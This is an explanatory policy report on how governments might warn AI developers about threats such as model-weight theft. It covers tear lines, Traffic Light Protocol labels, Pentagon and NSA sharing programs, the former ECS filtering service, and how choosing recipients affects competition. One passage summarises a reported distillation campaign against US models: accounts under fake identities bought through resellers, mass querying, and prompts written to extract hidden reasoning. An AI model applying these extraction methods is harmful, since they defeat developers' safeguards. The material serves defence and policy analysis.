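# Which AI Developers Should Receive Government Threat Warnings, and What Selective Warning Does to Competition

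## What is a government threat warning, and who might receive one?

A government threat warning is information that a government gives a company about an attack on that company or on firms like it. The attack may be under way, long over, or only suspected. AI developers are a fairly new audience for such warnings. A thief would most want a developer's model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and they compete with one another. An agency that learns of an attack on one of them must therefore decide whether to tell that company, all of them, or only the ones it trusts.

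A government threat warning differs from the other messages that pass between AI companies and governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions. Incident reporting is formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, after something has gone wrong. Incident response means containing the damage. A threat warning goes from the authority to the company, unlike most incident reports, and often concerns something the company has not noticed. The Forum's six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats among themselves. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to do the same with governments.

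### How a government can know first

A company sees little beyond its own network, but a government can gather evidence from the attackers. An intelligence agency that intercepts a foreign hacking unit's messages may learn of a theft before the victim suspects one. Police who seize a server that hackers used for storage may find other companies' files on it. A foreign partner's intelligence service may find similar evidence and pass it on, usually with conditions.

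The company has only a moderate chance of noticing an intrusion itself. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. In 52 percent of cases the victim found the first evidence itself, in 34 percent an outside party told it, and in 14 percent the attacker did. Mandiant does not separate governments from other outside parties, so governments told the victim in at most 34 percent of cases, and possibly far fewer. Attackers who announce themselves mostly want a ransom (they notified the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases), and a spy has no reason to reveal an intrusion.

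Espionage intrusions also go undetected for longer. In Mandiant's data, the median was 122 days before discovery, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that gives intruders a way back in, averaged 393 days. A company that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days would have lost the record of how the intruder entered, and some intruders deleted the logs. These findings are not specific to AI companies, and the figures probably understate how long intruders stay because they exclude intrusions that nobody ever finds.

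Model weights make the problem worse because a thief takes a copy, leaving the original file in place and the company's service running as before. The only evidence is traces of the copying, such as an odd login or a large transfer out of the network. Because weights are big files, an alert defender can notice the transfer, but only while it is happening or afterward in logs that still exist. Mandiant describes attackers who clone a machine's entire virtual disk from the storage layer underneath it, without touching the security software on the machine. Once a foreign laboratory runs the copied model on its own computers, it needs no further contact with the owner. From then on, an intelligence agency may be the only party on the owner's side able to detect the theft.

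### Four kinds of warning

The simplest warning is a list of indicators, technical signs of an attack that defenders can search for or block. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) gives examples such as the internet address of a server that controls malicious software, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and the subject line of a malicious email. A company can load these into its firewall or search its old logs for them within hours. An indicator usually doesn't reveal who the earlier victims were, so an agency can share it with any firm that might face the same attacker. One reason for some restraint is that the attacker may see the list too. An attacker who learns that defenders have an address can switch to another or pick a less protected target, a reaction that Johnson and colleagues call threat shifting. The list also doesn't help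 a firm that lacks the tools and staff to use it.

A description of an attacker's methods stays useful longer than a list of addresses, because methods are harder to change. The clearest AI example concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House said that it had information on foreign campaigns to distill American frontier models (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). It named no company behind the campaigns but promised to share more about them with industry (Defense One, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the memorandum as the first major US response to complaints from developers.

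A detailed public advisory followed on 8 September, from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, quoted the agencies' phrase for the tactics: "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The Japanese summary in ITmedia's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態* (2026) sets out the alleged method step by step:

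- The Chinese firms bought access through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that hide where a customer is, and opened large numbers of accounts under invented identities.
- They sent thousands to millions of queries per subject area, over days or months.
- Because American developers hide their models' internal reasoning, the firms wrote prompts that led the models to spell out their reasoning step by step.
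- They checked the answers for quality, in case a developer was deliberately degrading them.

Any developer that sells access to a model can use such a description, whether or not these firms have attacked it. It therefore makes sense to warn the whole industry, and publishing the warning has few drawbacks. Distillation is also an easy case because the copying runs through the developer's own service and the developer holds the records. The agencies could mainly help by identifying who was behind the accounts, and the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

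A notice to a named victim goes to far fewer recipients. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) lists identifying and notifying victims among the steps the agency may take when it receives information about an attack on AI systems. A useful notice would identify the affected system, the dates and whatever the attacker is thought to have taken. The victim can act on these details, while a rival can do little with the victim's name except exploit it commercially. The victim is therefore the only obvious recipient, provided the agency knows who it is.

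That proviso often fails for the fourth kind, a report that a stolen model may be in foreign hands. The agency might know the size of the files and some of the model's structure, and have a few samples of its output, but still be unsure whose model it is. The owner needs the report to find and close the breach. Other developers have a weaker claim to it, but the same intruder may have entered their systems the same way. Any of them may also turn out to be the owner, so the report's content alone does not settle who should receive it.

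Real warnings mix these kinds. The September advisory described methods and listed the models under attack, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. An agency can also split a warning, sending the indicators to many companies and the account of the breach to one.

### Classification, tear lines and the Traffic Light Protocol

Much of what an intelligence agency knows is classified, which means the law restricts it to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Johnson and colleagues note that obtaining clearances takes companies time and money, and that many companies employ people who are not US citizens and cannot hold a clearance. The engineer best able to search a developer's logs may therefore be unable to read a warning about what to look for.

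Agencies usually get around this with a tear line, a portion of a secret report that gives its substance without the sources and methods, at a lower classification or none. *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, governs the practice. Agencies must answer an urgent request for a tear line within 24 hours and a routine one generally within seven days. A request is urgent if it concerns an imminent or immediate threat to Americans or to the United States, and officials could disagree about whether a completed theft qualifies. An agency may leave out material from sensitive foreign liaison sources, or from foreign governments that restricted its use, which can include the details that would convince a company. The directive does not cover purely criminal investigations,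 so a warning based on a server that police seized may come by another route.

Two of the directive's requirements affect the choice of recipients. A request for a tear line must state who is to receive it, so the requester has to propose recipients before the text is written. If an agency changes its assessment of a source's credibility, it must tell everyone who received the tear line, so sending it to more companies means having more to correct if the first report was wrong.

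The sender of unclassified information can still limit how widely it is shared. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels for doing this, and CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains them case by case.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| RED | Nobody beyond the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues in the same organization who need to know |
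| AMBER | The same colleagues, and clients who need to know |
| GREEN | Peers in the recipient's community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention, and CISA points out that, unlike classification, they are not legally binding. In the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), the government also commits to following the labels that companies put on information they volunteer, unless doing so conflicts with law or policy.

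For AI developers, the choice between AMBER and GREEN largely determines whether a firm that receives a warning can share it with its rivals. A developer may not pass an AMBER warning to a competitor, or even to an outside contractor that runs its security, unless the sender agrees. It may share a GREEN warning with peers in its community, and if the sender has not defined that community, recipients should take it to be everyone who works in cyber defense. An agency that wants to reach only frontier developers has to write that on the document.

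### Three rules for choosing recipients

Under a victim-only rule, the government warns only the company that the evidence suggests is the target. Under an all-developer rule, it warns every company that meets a published definition of frontier developer, which existing laws base on computing power or revenue. Under a trusted-firm rule, it warns only companies it has vetted, contracted with or invited, as the Pentagon does in its voluntary program for exchanging threat information with defense contractors.

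The last two differ in who controls admission, even when the same large companies would qualify under both. A company can work out from a published definition whether it qualifies, but someone else decides whether to admit it to a trusted circle. Membership lists are a poor substitute for a definition. The September advisory listed xAI's Grok among the targeted models, but xAI is not one of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, so an agency that had warned only the Forum's members would not have warned xAI.

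### A case with five developers

We can compare the rules using a hypothetical case. An American intelligence agency learns that a foreign military unit holds what looks like the weights of an American company's model. The agency cannot tell whose model it is, but its analysts estimate a 50 percent chance that it came from developer A, 20 percent from B, 15 percent from C, 10 percent from D and 5 percent from E. None of the five has reported a theft, and the agency does not know how the weights were taken or whether the intruder still has access.

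The percentages are invented for illustration. Making them add up to 100 assumes that the files are a true copy of somebody's weights and that the owner is one of these five companies. An actual agency could not be sure of either. A model distilled from an American one may answer much as the original does, so similar output is weak evidence of stolen weights. The credibility labels that agencies attach to some tear lines, "undetermined" and "potentially credible", would not convey the analysts' doubt, because they describe the source of the report, not the odds that a given company is the owner.

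The agency could reduce its uncertainty by comparing the foreign files with the originals. But the developers have the originals, and asking a developer for a comparison would itself warn that developer.

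## Can an AI developer join the Pentagon's program for defense contractors?

Some AI developers can join the Pentagon's voluntary Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity Program, but only those that hold the right kind of Pentagon data. Even then, the rules would by default stop them from using the program's warnings on the computers where they keep their model weights. The program began in 2008 with 16 companies, according to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which runs its operations. In the hypothetical case, an agency could use the program at once to warn the five developers, but it would reach only those that had already joined.

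### How a company joins and what it receives

A contractor applies through DIBNet, the program's website, using a form that the department estimates takes 20 minutes. The company can read the Framework Agreement, the standard contract for sharing information, only after officials verify that it is eligible. When one contractor asked to see the agreement before applying, the department replied that fact sheets were public but the agreement would come after verification. This exchange appears in *Department of Defense (DoD)’s Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities*, the 2024 Federal Register notice that set the current eligibility rules.

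The company also names the employees who will receive information and gives their citizenship and any security clearances, which the government confirms. The program charges no fee, but ExecutiveGov, a federal contracting trade outlet, reported in 2026 that members need a digital certificate for encrypted email, which costs a few hundred dollars.

A member can then log in to DIBNet and download threat reports as documents or data files, or have its own software fetch them. DC3's brochure *DoD–Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)* lists daily indicators, several hundred reports a year on hacking groups and their campaigns, free malware analysis, and a 24-hour hotline. DC3 downgrades some classified information so that it can share it with members. It also offers a tool that automatically blocks malicious traffic, according to its *DCISE Resources*.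 ExecutiveGov reported that up to 95 percent of the program's threat data does not appear in commercial sources. That figure is a maximum and does not measure how useful the data is, but it suggests that a company outside the program could not simply buy the same warnings.

Members both send and receive information. When one reports an attack, DC3 analyzes the report and alerts the others without naming that member, unless it has waived anonymity. A 2024 presentation by DC3 lists "market competitors" among the members, so the program already sends the same warnings to companies that bid against each other.

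Basic membership covers only unclassified reports. To receive classified warnings electronically, a company needs a facility clearance at the Secret level or above, approved storage for secret material, an account for communications security equipment, and access to the department's secure voice and data systems. An AI developer without these would depend on the agency to write a tear line.

### Eligibility since 2012

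The department has widened the program twice since it first published rules for it. The numbers are its own estimates, from the Federal Register.

| Rule | Who could join | Eligible companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Contractors with a clearance and the means to safeguard classified information | 2,650 |
| 2015 | All contractors with a clearance at the Secret level or above | 8,500 in 2015; 12,000 in 2022 |
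| 2024 | Any contractor with an unclassified system that holds covered defense information | up to 80,000 |

In 2024 the department dropped the clearance requirement, which made an estimated 68,000 more companies eligible. One reason was demand from companies that did not qualify. Ineligible contractors submitted eight of the program's 80 applications in 2016 (10 percent) and about 120 of 266 in 2022 (45 percent). The department also reasoned that smaller contractors have less to spend on security and so give attackers a way to reach the same military information.

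The total of 80,000 is a maximum. It counts companies whose contracts contain a standard clause on reporting cyber incidents, and the department acknowledges that the clause can appear in contracts that don't involve sharing covered information.

Few of the newly eligible companies have joined. The program had about 1,000 members at the time of the rule, and the department forecast 1,780 in the first year, 2,580 in the second and 8,000 by the ninth. In April 2026, two years after the rule took effect, DC3's *Partnership Ecosystem* (2026) counted more than 1,200 industry partners. DC3 slides from the same year put the number above 1,300. (A 2025 count in DC3's *Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment Overview* also exceeded 1,300, but it included government agencies, so the lower April 2026 figure does not show a decline.) Membership was about half the forecast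 for the second year and less than 2 percent of the maximum eligible population. The program had also stopped admitting contractors for a time, which may explain part of the shortfall, though ExecutiveGov called the pause brief.

Widening eligibility does not by itself let an agency warn many more companies, because companies still have to enroll before an emergency. The enrollment requirement matters less for frontier developers than for defense contractors, because there are few enough developers for an official to phone each one and ask it to sign up, if the rules allowed it to join.

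### The test is whose data a company holds

A contractor qualifies if it owns or operates a "covered contractor information system", which means an unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information. The regulation, available as eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), defines covered defense information by two conditions, and both must hold:

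- Law, regulation or government policy requires people to protect the information or limit its circulation. Technical data with a military or space application is the main example.
- The information belongs to the work under a Pentagon agreement. Either the department identified it and supplied it for that work, or the contractor collected, developed, used or stored it in support of the work.

The weights of a commercial model fail the second condition because the developer trained the model for its own business. The cost of training and what a foreign military could do with a copy make no difference. A laboratory with the most capable model in the world cannot join the program if it lacks the kind of controlled information that qualifies a machine shop, such as a single drawing of an aircraft part kept on an office server.

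Weights might qualify if a developer adapted its model for a weapons project under a Pentagon contract, because it would have developed the adapted weights in support of that contract. The regulation's definition of technical information includes technical data and computer software, but the department would still have to accept that weights are one or the other. The original commercial model would remain uncovered. If the developer did all of this work on a classified network, the adapted weights would not help it join the program, because only unclassified systems count.

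### Three developers

If a developer has a contract to adapt its model for engineers who maintain military aircraft, the department would probably send it maintenance data that the developer must protect. If the developer keeps that data on its own unclassified servers, it can join without a clearance. A developer that sells the Pentagon ordinary subscriptions and never receives protected information could not join, despite its contract, because it has no covered system.

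It is less clear whether a developer that sells to the Pentagon only through a cloud company can join. Subcontractors count as contractors under the regulation, but a license that lets a cloud company resell a model may not be a subcontract. Even if it is, the developer's eligibility also depends on where the data goes. When the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, military users' documents pass through the cloud company's systems and never reach the developer. In that case, the cloud company can join, but the developer probably cannot.

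The developer also could not count on the cloud company to pass warnings on, because members may not share the program's information outside their organization unless the government authorizes it. If the cloud company learned through the program of an attempt to steal the developer's model, it would need written permission to tell the developer.

A startup with no defense work cannot join. The department has said it will refer ineligible applicants to other agencies that handle cybersecurity. That may help a startup that applies in a quiet period, but most companies with no military customers would never think to apply.

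These distinctions make a large difference in the five-developer case. Suppose that B and D hold covered information and have joined the program, that A sells only through a cloud company, and that C and E do no defense work. A notice sent through the program would have a 30 percent chance of reaching the owner of the stolen weights. If A and B swapped sales arrangements, so that A was in the program and B was not, the chance would be 60 percent, even with the same theft and the same evidence.

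### Where a member may use a warning

Suppose developer A does qualify and downloads a list of internet addresses used by a foreign hacking unit. Its security team wants to search for them in the logs of the research cluster where it keeps its weights, but by default it may not. Under the eCFR text, members may use government information only on systems in the United States that hold covered defense information or that they use to provide "operationally critical support". That phrase refers to supplies and services that the government has designated as critical for airlift, sealift, other transport or logistics in a military operation, so an AI service doesn't qualify merely because the military relies on it. A commercial research cluster would rarely be either kind of system.

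The government can authorize other uses in writing. The regulation explains how a member can ask to use information on systems abroad or share it with an employee who is not a US citizen. It sets out no such procedure for a commercial system inside the United States, so a developer would have to rely on the general exception. Officials might well agree, since they have no obvious interest in letting a foreign state keep the weights. But getting permission would take time, and an intruder might still be copying files while the developer waited.

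The restriction also works against good security practice. A developer that keeps a customer's sensitive data separate from its own research is not allowed to use the warnings to protect its research cluster, but it could argue that the whole system was covered if it mixed the two.

It is hard to know how strictly anyone applies this. An analyst who has seen a malicious address on one network is unlikely to ignore it on another, and the department might not object. But lawyers at a company that has signed a Framework Agreement would want the department's permission in writing.

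Several other terms would be awkward for AI companies in particular:

- Members may share the information only with employees who are US citizens and need it, even when it is unclassified.
- A member that uses an outside security firm must get the government's approval before showing it anything.
- Members may not sell the information or build it into products. A developer that trained a commercial cybersecurity model on the reports would probably break this rule.
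- When a company's status as a defense contractor changes, it must return the information or destroy it, as the government directs.

That last term makes access to warnings depend on good relations with the customer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies on military and intelligence AI. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing. The White House evidently foresaw that a policy dispute could also cut a company off from warnings. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk had already made this more likely.

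### The NSA's easier test and its work with AI developers

The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, offers contractors a separate set of free services through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. These are easier to qualify for, because a company does not need a system that holds covered defense information. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, it needs either an active contract with the department (which the page calls by its current name, the Department of War), as a prime contractor or a subcontractor, or access to non-public department information. The developer that sells the Pentagon ordinary subscriptions would qualify, and so would the one that sells through a cloud company, if their arrangement is a subcontract. The startup would still not qualify.

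The services include a filter that stops a company's computers from connecting to known malicious domains, a search for weak points in its internet-facing systems, and a secure channel between its analysts and the agency's. They draw on non-public indicators, derived partly from signals intelligence. Hundreds of companies have enrolled in the intelligence exchange. Signing up can take less than 30 minutes, and customers do not have to report incidents to the center. The DIB program confines its services to systems with Pentagon data. The agency publicly describes the purpose of its own services as protecting that data, but does not state the same limit.

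The center also houses a unit for AI, announced in 2023 as the AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, spoke of making sure that foreign actors "can't steal America’s innovative AI capabilities", according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*. The agency has since renamed the unit, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* lists model theft among the threats the unit addresses. However, the unit's stated mission is the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry, which concerns developers mainly as suppliers.

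The June memorandum gives the unit a broader task. Together with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence, it has 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, better data center security, and technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". A developer would not need a contract, and the partnership would protect its own technology, which the DIB program was not meant to do.

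But the White House text gives companies little to rely on. It lists what partnerships "may" include, its implementation depends on available funds, and it creates no right a company could enforce. It also does not define which companies' technology counts as the most advanced, so officials decide whom to approach.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, described extensive discussions with leading companies and said the agency wanted access to every model. He did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing program. Under a companion executive order, the NSA's director also determines which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Testing a model is different from warning its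 owner about a thief, but an agency that tests a company's models has someone there to call with a warning. Because no list of participants has been published, a developer's rivals and customers cannot tell whether the agency has such a contact at that developer.

The agencies published their September advisory on distillation, so it required no such contact. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reported that they advised developers to look for unusual accounts and prompts, to alter answers subtly when they suspected copying, and to share more intelligence with cloud platforms and one another. The agencies would be very unlikely to publish a report that a foreign military unit holds a particular developer's weights.

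### Why tie warnings to contracts?

Contracts give the department a clear legal basis, so an official who sends a warning through the DIB program does not have to work out whether the Pentagon may assist a private company. In the Federal Register, the department cites statutes on contractors' incident reports and on help for contractors that support military operations, as well as its role as lead agency for the security of the defense industry. None of these authorities specifically concerns AI developers.

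Contracts also carry duties that the government can enforce. A contractor must report an incident that affects covered information within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and give the department access for forensic analysis if asked. These duties apply whether or not the contractor has joined the program. They would be useful after a model theft, because the agency that gave the warning would want to know how the thief got in and what else was taken. But they have the same gap as the rules on use. If the thief took weights from a separate research cluster and touched no covered information, the developer would normally owe the Pentagon no report under this regulation. Program members also do not have to act on the warnings they receive.

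The third advantage is that the government already knows whom to warn. Before anything goes wrong, it has verified the company, confirmed its contacts, and signed a confidentiality agreement with it, which helps a good deal when a warning is urgent. But the department's knowledge of its contractors is incomplete. In 2024 it was still working on ways to find out which of them hold covered information.

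The main objection to using the DIB program for AI developers is that its stated purpose is to safeguard Defense Department information on contractors' networks, and a thief who attacks an AI developer probably wants something else. For a maker of fighter aircraft, that information includes many of the company's own most valuable secrets, because they are designs it produced for the Pentagon. An AI developer's most valuable secret is a model it built for the commercial market, and military work may be a small part of its business.

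The Pentagon has an interest in protecting the weights of models it uses, since an enemy with a copy could study them for weaknesses. That interest would justify extending the definition of a covered system to any system that holds the weights of a model in military use. The change would admit the developer that sells through a cloud company and let members use warnings on the research cluster. It would not help the startup with no defense work, even though a foreign military could make just as much use of its model.

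## Can a company be protected by a warning it never sees?

A company can benefit from a warning it never sees if the warning contains an indicator that somebody else can block on its behalf. The US government's Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS) program worked this way from 2013 until at least 2023. The government gave secret indicators to a few accredited network companies, which checked their customers' traffic and stopped whatever matched. For most of that time customers needed no tie to the Pentagon, so an AI startup could have bought the service. It would have helped against an attacker whose tools the government already knew, but a developer could not have learned from it that someone had already copied its weights.

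### How the filtering worked

Agencies across the government, including the intelligence agencies, supplied the indicators. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, checked each one for relevance and private data. They then sent the approved ones to the providers over a classified channel, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). The material could be classified as high as Top Secret.

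A fact sheet that CISA issued in 2021 lists three services:

- Blocking malicious domains. Malware often carries the name of the server that controls it, and an infected computer has to look up that name to find the server. The provider handled the customer's lookups and blocked access to names on the government's list, which cut the malware off from its controller.
- Email filtering. The provider scanned incoming messages and blocked those that matched an indicator before an employee could open them.
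- Traffic analysis, which DHS added later. The provider looked for signs of malicious activity in records of the customer's network connections and alerted the customer. This service did not block anything.

CISA's *Detection and Prevention* stressed that ECS was "not a threat feed". Customers were protected without seeing the list of threats, so they didn't need secure facilities or employees with clearances. This would suit AI developers that employ engineers who are not US citizens, because the DIB program's rules exclude those engineers.

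Customers did learn that the filter had caught something. Lumen's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services*, a sales page from one of the providers, lists notifications and weekly reports along with the blocking. Lumen charged per seat, on contracts of one to three years.

### Many possible customers, few providers

At first, only operators of critical infrastructure could become customers, and DHS checked that each applicant belonged to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The department later opened the program to every public and private organization based in the United States, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. An AI developer could then join by finding a provider and paying, without having to show that it held any particular kind of data.

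The government was far more selective about who could hold the secrets. A provider had to get security clearances for its facilities and staff and submit its network design for review, a process that could take eight months. Around 2016, DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* listed four accredited providers: AT&T, CenturyLink, Lockheed Martin and Verizon. By 2021 there were three: AT&T, Lumen (CenturyLink's new name) and the satellite company Viasat. In March 2023, Viasat (2023) announced that it was the only one.

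A company could also apply to become an "operational implementer", which received the indicators itself and used them only on its own network. It had to meet the same security requirements as a provider.

### The 2011 pilot

ECS grew out of a trial the Pentagon began in May 2011. AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink filtered internet traffic for fifteen defense contractors, using NSA "signatures", patterns that identify malicious code or suspicious network behavior. EPIC, a privacy organization that sought records on the trial, names Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman among the contractors on its *FOIA Cases* page. The NSA said it would not monitor the contractors' networks directly.

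About halfway through the planned 90-day trial, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. The trial had also shown officials hundreds of signatures they would not otherwise have seen, according to the Department of Defense's *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses* (2011).

A Carnegie Mellon University evaluation commissioned by the Pentagon was less favorable. The Pentagon gave the study to Congress but did not publish it, so its findings are known only through the Washington Post's coverage. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of that coverage, the trial detected 52 cases of malicious activity, and only two were detected using NSA data the companies did not already have. The Benton Institute's summary, *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, adds that the early signatures were "stale when deployed".

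Lynn's claim and the evaluation can both be true, because a filter can stop hundreds of intrusions that the customer's own defenses would also have stopped, and the evaluators were measuring what the secret data added. The evaluation is still weak evidence about the approach in general. It rests on 52 cases, and either of the two extra detections could have prevented a serious theft. The participants were large contractors, which tend to have good defenses, and the evaluators thought companies with less mature security could gain more.

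The largest AI developers probably resemble those contractors, at least in what they can spend on security. A small laboratory with a valuable model and few security staff might gain more from the same filter.

The study also concluded that internet carriers could be trusted with NSA data, which made a larger program possible. DHS took over the relationship with the carriers in 2012, and its *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2013) described the program under its new name the following January. A month later, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which required the department to extend the service from defense contractors to all 16 sectors.

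### What the inspector general found in 2014

The expansion went slowly. By March 2014 the service had customers in three of the 16 sectors (defense, energy and communications), and by May it had 40 customers. Only two providers were operating. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or operational implementers, but most lacked the security required to qualify, and DHS had finished vetting only one provider.

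DHS had left most of the selling to the providers and had not approached potential customers itself. The DHS Office of Inspector General warned that, without new customers, providers might have neither the money nor the incentive to take part. The department agreed to do more outreach and assign more staff to vetting.

The indicators were also a problem. DHS sent the providers 50 to 60 of them three times a week. One provider told the auditors that some were redundant and most were unclassified and available from other sources. That is only one company's opinion, but it fits the pilot's result. Analysts reviewed the indicators by hand and could not confirm that they were accurate or unique to the program. A new system for managing and analyzing them went into service in May 2014, but the auditors did not measure whether it improved the indicators.

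Accuracy matters more when customers can't see the list of blocked sites. If a filter wrongly blocks a site that researchers need, the company can complain to its provider but can't examine the evidence for the block.

### How ECS ended

CISA has never clearly explained the end of ECS. Its page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* is now labeled as archived, with a notice that it may not reflect current programs, but it gives no closing date or reason. Viasat's March 2023 announcement appears to be the latest dated evidence that anyone was selling the service, so ECS probably ended after that.

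The most likely explanation is commercial. Providers had to pay for secure facilities and cleared staff to sell indicators that, based on the evidence from 2012 and 2014, customers could mostly get elsewhere. The fall from four providers to one is consistent with this. In a press release promoting its version, Viasat claimed that it could detect threats up to six months before other commercial indicators did. If that was accurate, the indicators had become much more valuable since the pilot.

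Technical change may also have played a part. EINSTEIN, the government's filtering system for civilian agencies, was meant to give them protection equivalent to ECS. At a 2023 U.S. congressional hearing, a speaker criticized it for struggling with encrypted traffic and looking only for activity already known to be malicious. EINSTEIN had also missed the SolarWinds breach, in which intruders hid malware in updates to widely used software. According to Federal News Network, CISA officials replied that the system was not designed to find unknown threats. The same limits would apply to a commercial filter that worked from a similar list of known threats.

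No program has replaced ECS for companies in general. Government-backed filtering survives mainly for organizations with closer ties to the state:

- Defense contractors can use the NSA's domain filter, which also works through commercial providers. It began as a pilot in 2020, when an NSA official said that it could cut malware attacks on a network by 92 percent, according to FCW's *NSA launches pilot program to secure defense contractors* (2020). That is the agency's own figure, from six weeks of use.
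- Federal agencies have a protective lookup service, which CISA (2022) describes as the successor to EINSTEIN's domain blocking.
- State and local governments have had a domain-blocking service through their own information-sharing center. The federal government partly paid for it, but Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap as federal funding for MS-ISAC* reported that this funding was drying up.

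CISA's closest offering for private companies is a set of commercial security services for critical infrastructure, which Congress ordered in fiscal 2023. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program* (2025) lists energy, water, communications, healthcare and transportation as the target sectors, but not information technology, where an AI developer would most naturally fit. CISA does not present the program as a successor to ECS, and the program depends on Congress for funding each year. Cybersecurity Dive has since reported that CISA's proposed budget would reduce investment in shared services.

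The government has also sought to make fewer indicators secret. In 2023 CISA and other agencies were planning to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of indicators held in classified systems, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. A developer's security team can receive these indicators directly and search its old logs for them, which would be more useful after a theft than filtering new traffic.

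### Would the same model work for AI developers?

The main attraction for AI developers is that officials would not have to choose among rivals. If the government learned of a malicious domain from an attack on one developer, a provider could also block it for that developer's rivals, without their needing to know about the attack. A company could still choose not to pay for the service and go without this protection.

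Secret indicators would be safer in a filter than in a document sent to five companies, though not completely safe. An attacker who finds that its malware can no longer reach a server may guess that someone has identified it. An agency that fears this will keep its most sensitive indicators out of the filter, which may be one reason the ECS lists contained so much ordinary material.

The filter also works only if the agency has an indicator to give the provider. In the five-developer case it has none, because it does not know how the thief took the weights. Suppose it then learns the address of a server that the foreign military unit uses. If all five developers were customers, their providers could watch for connections to that server, and an alert on B's network would be good evidence that the unit had been inside that network. But the agency might have to rely on B to report the alert,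 because CISA said that ECS did not let it monitor private networks or collect communications, even by proxy.

If the thief had finished months earlier and abandoned the server, the filter would produce no alert. B might then assume that its network was clean when its weights were already running on a foreign computer. No filter can provide notice of the theft itself, which B would need to close the breach.

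Even if the filter caught something, B would know too little to judge how serious it was. Its engineers would see that a machine had tried to reach a blocked domain, but not whether the domain belonged to a criminal gang or a military unit that collects model weights. They might wipe the machine as routine maintenance and destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in.

Protection also depends on which traffic the provider handles. A carrier that filters a developer's office email and domain lookups may keep an intruder out of the office network. It will not see someone copy the model weights out of a rented data center whose traffic takes another route, or an employee carry them out on a drive. It would also add little protection against distillation, which the developer can already trace in its own records.

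Warning is still selective under this arrangement, but the selection is among security companies instead of their customers. Accredited companies could sell government information that their competitors could not. Lumen advertised that it was one of only three carriers approved to sell the service outside the federal government, and Viasat promoted intelligence that customers could get nowhere else. The government had good reason to vet companies, since the indicators could be Top Secret, but the vetting also protected those that passed from competition. By 2023, a customer unhappy with Viasat's price or service had no other provider.

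### When the provider also builds frontier models

A cloud company is better placed than a telephone carrier to protect model weights, because it often runs the computers that hold them. It can see large transfers between machines in its data centers and unusual access to stored files. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft both rent out computing and develop advanced models. If the government gave one of them secret indicators, it would be asking that company to protect its rivals.

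ECS is only a partial precedent. The providers DHS and CISA named were all telecommunications companies except Lockheed Martin, which had been one of the protected contractors in the pilot. Once DHS had accredited Lockheed, a competing contractor such as Northrop Grumman could have bought the service from it, but could also have gone to AT&T, CenturyLink or Verizon. AI developers would have less choice, because moving a large model and its training to another cloud is slow and expensive, and the other cloud provider may also be a competitor.

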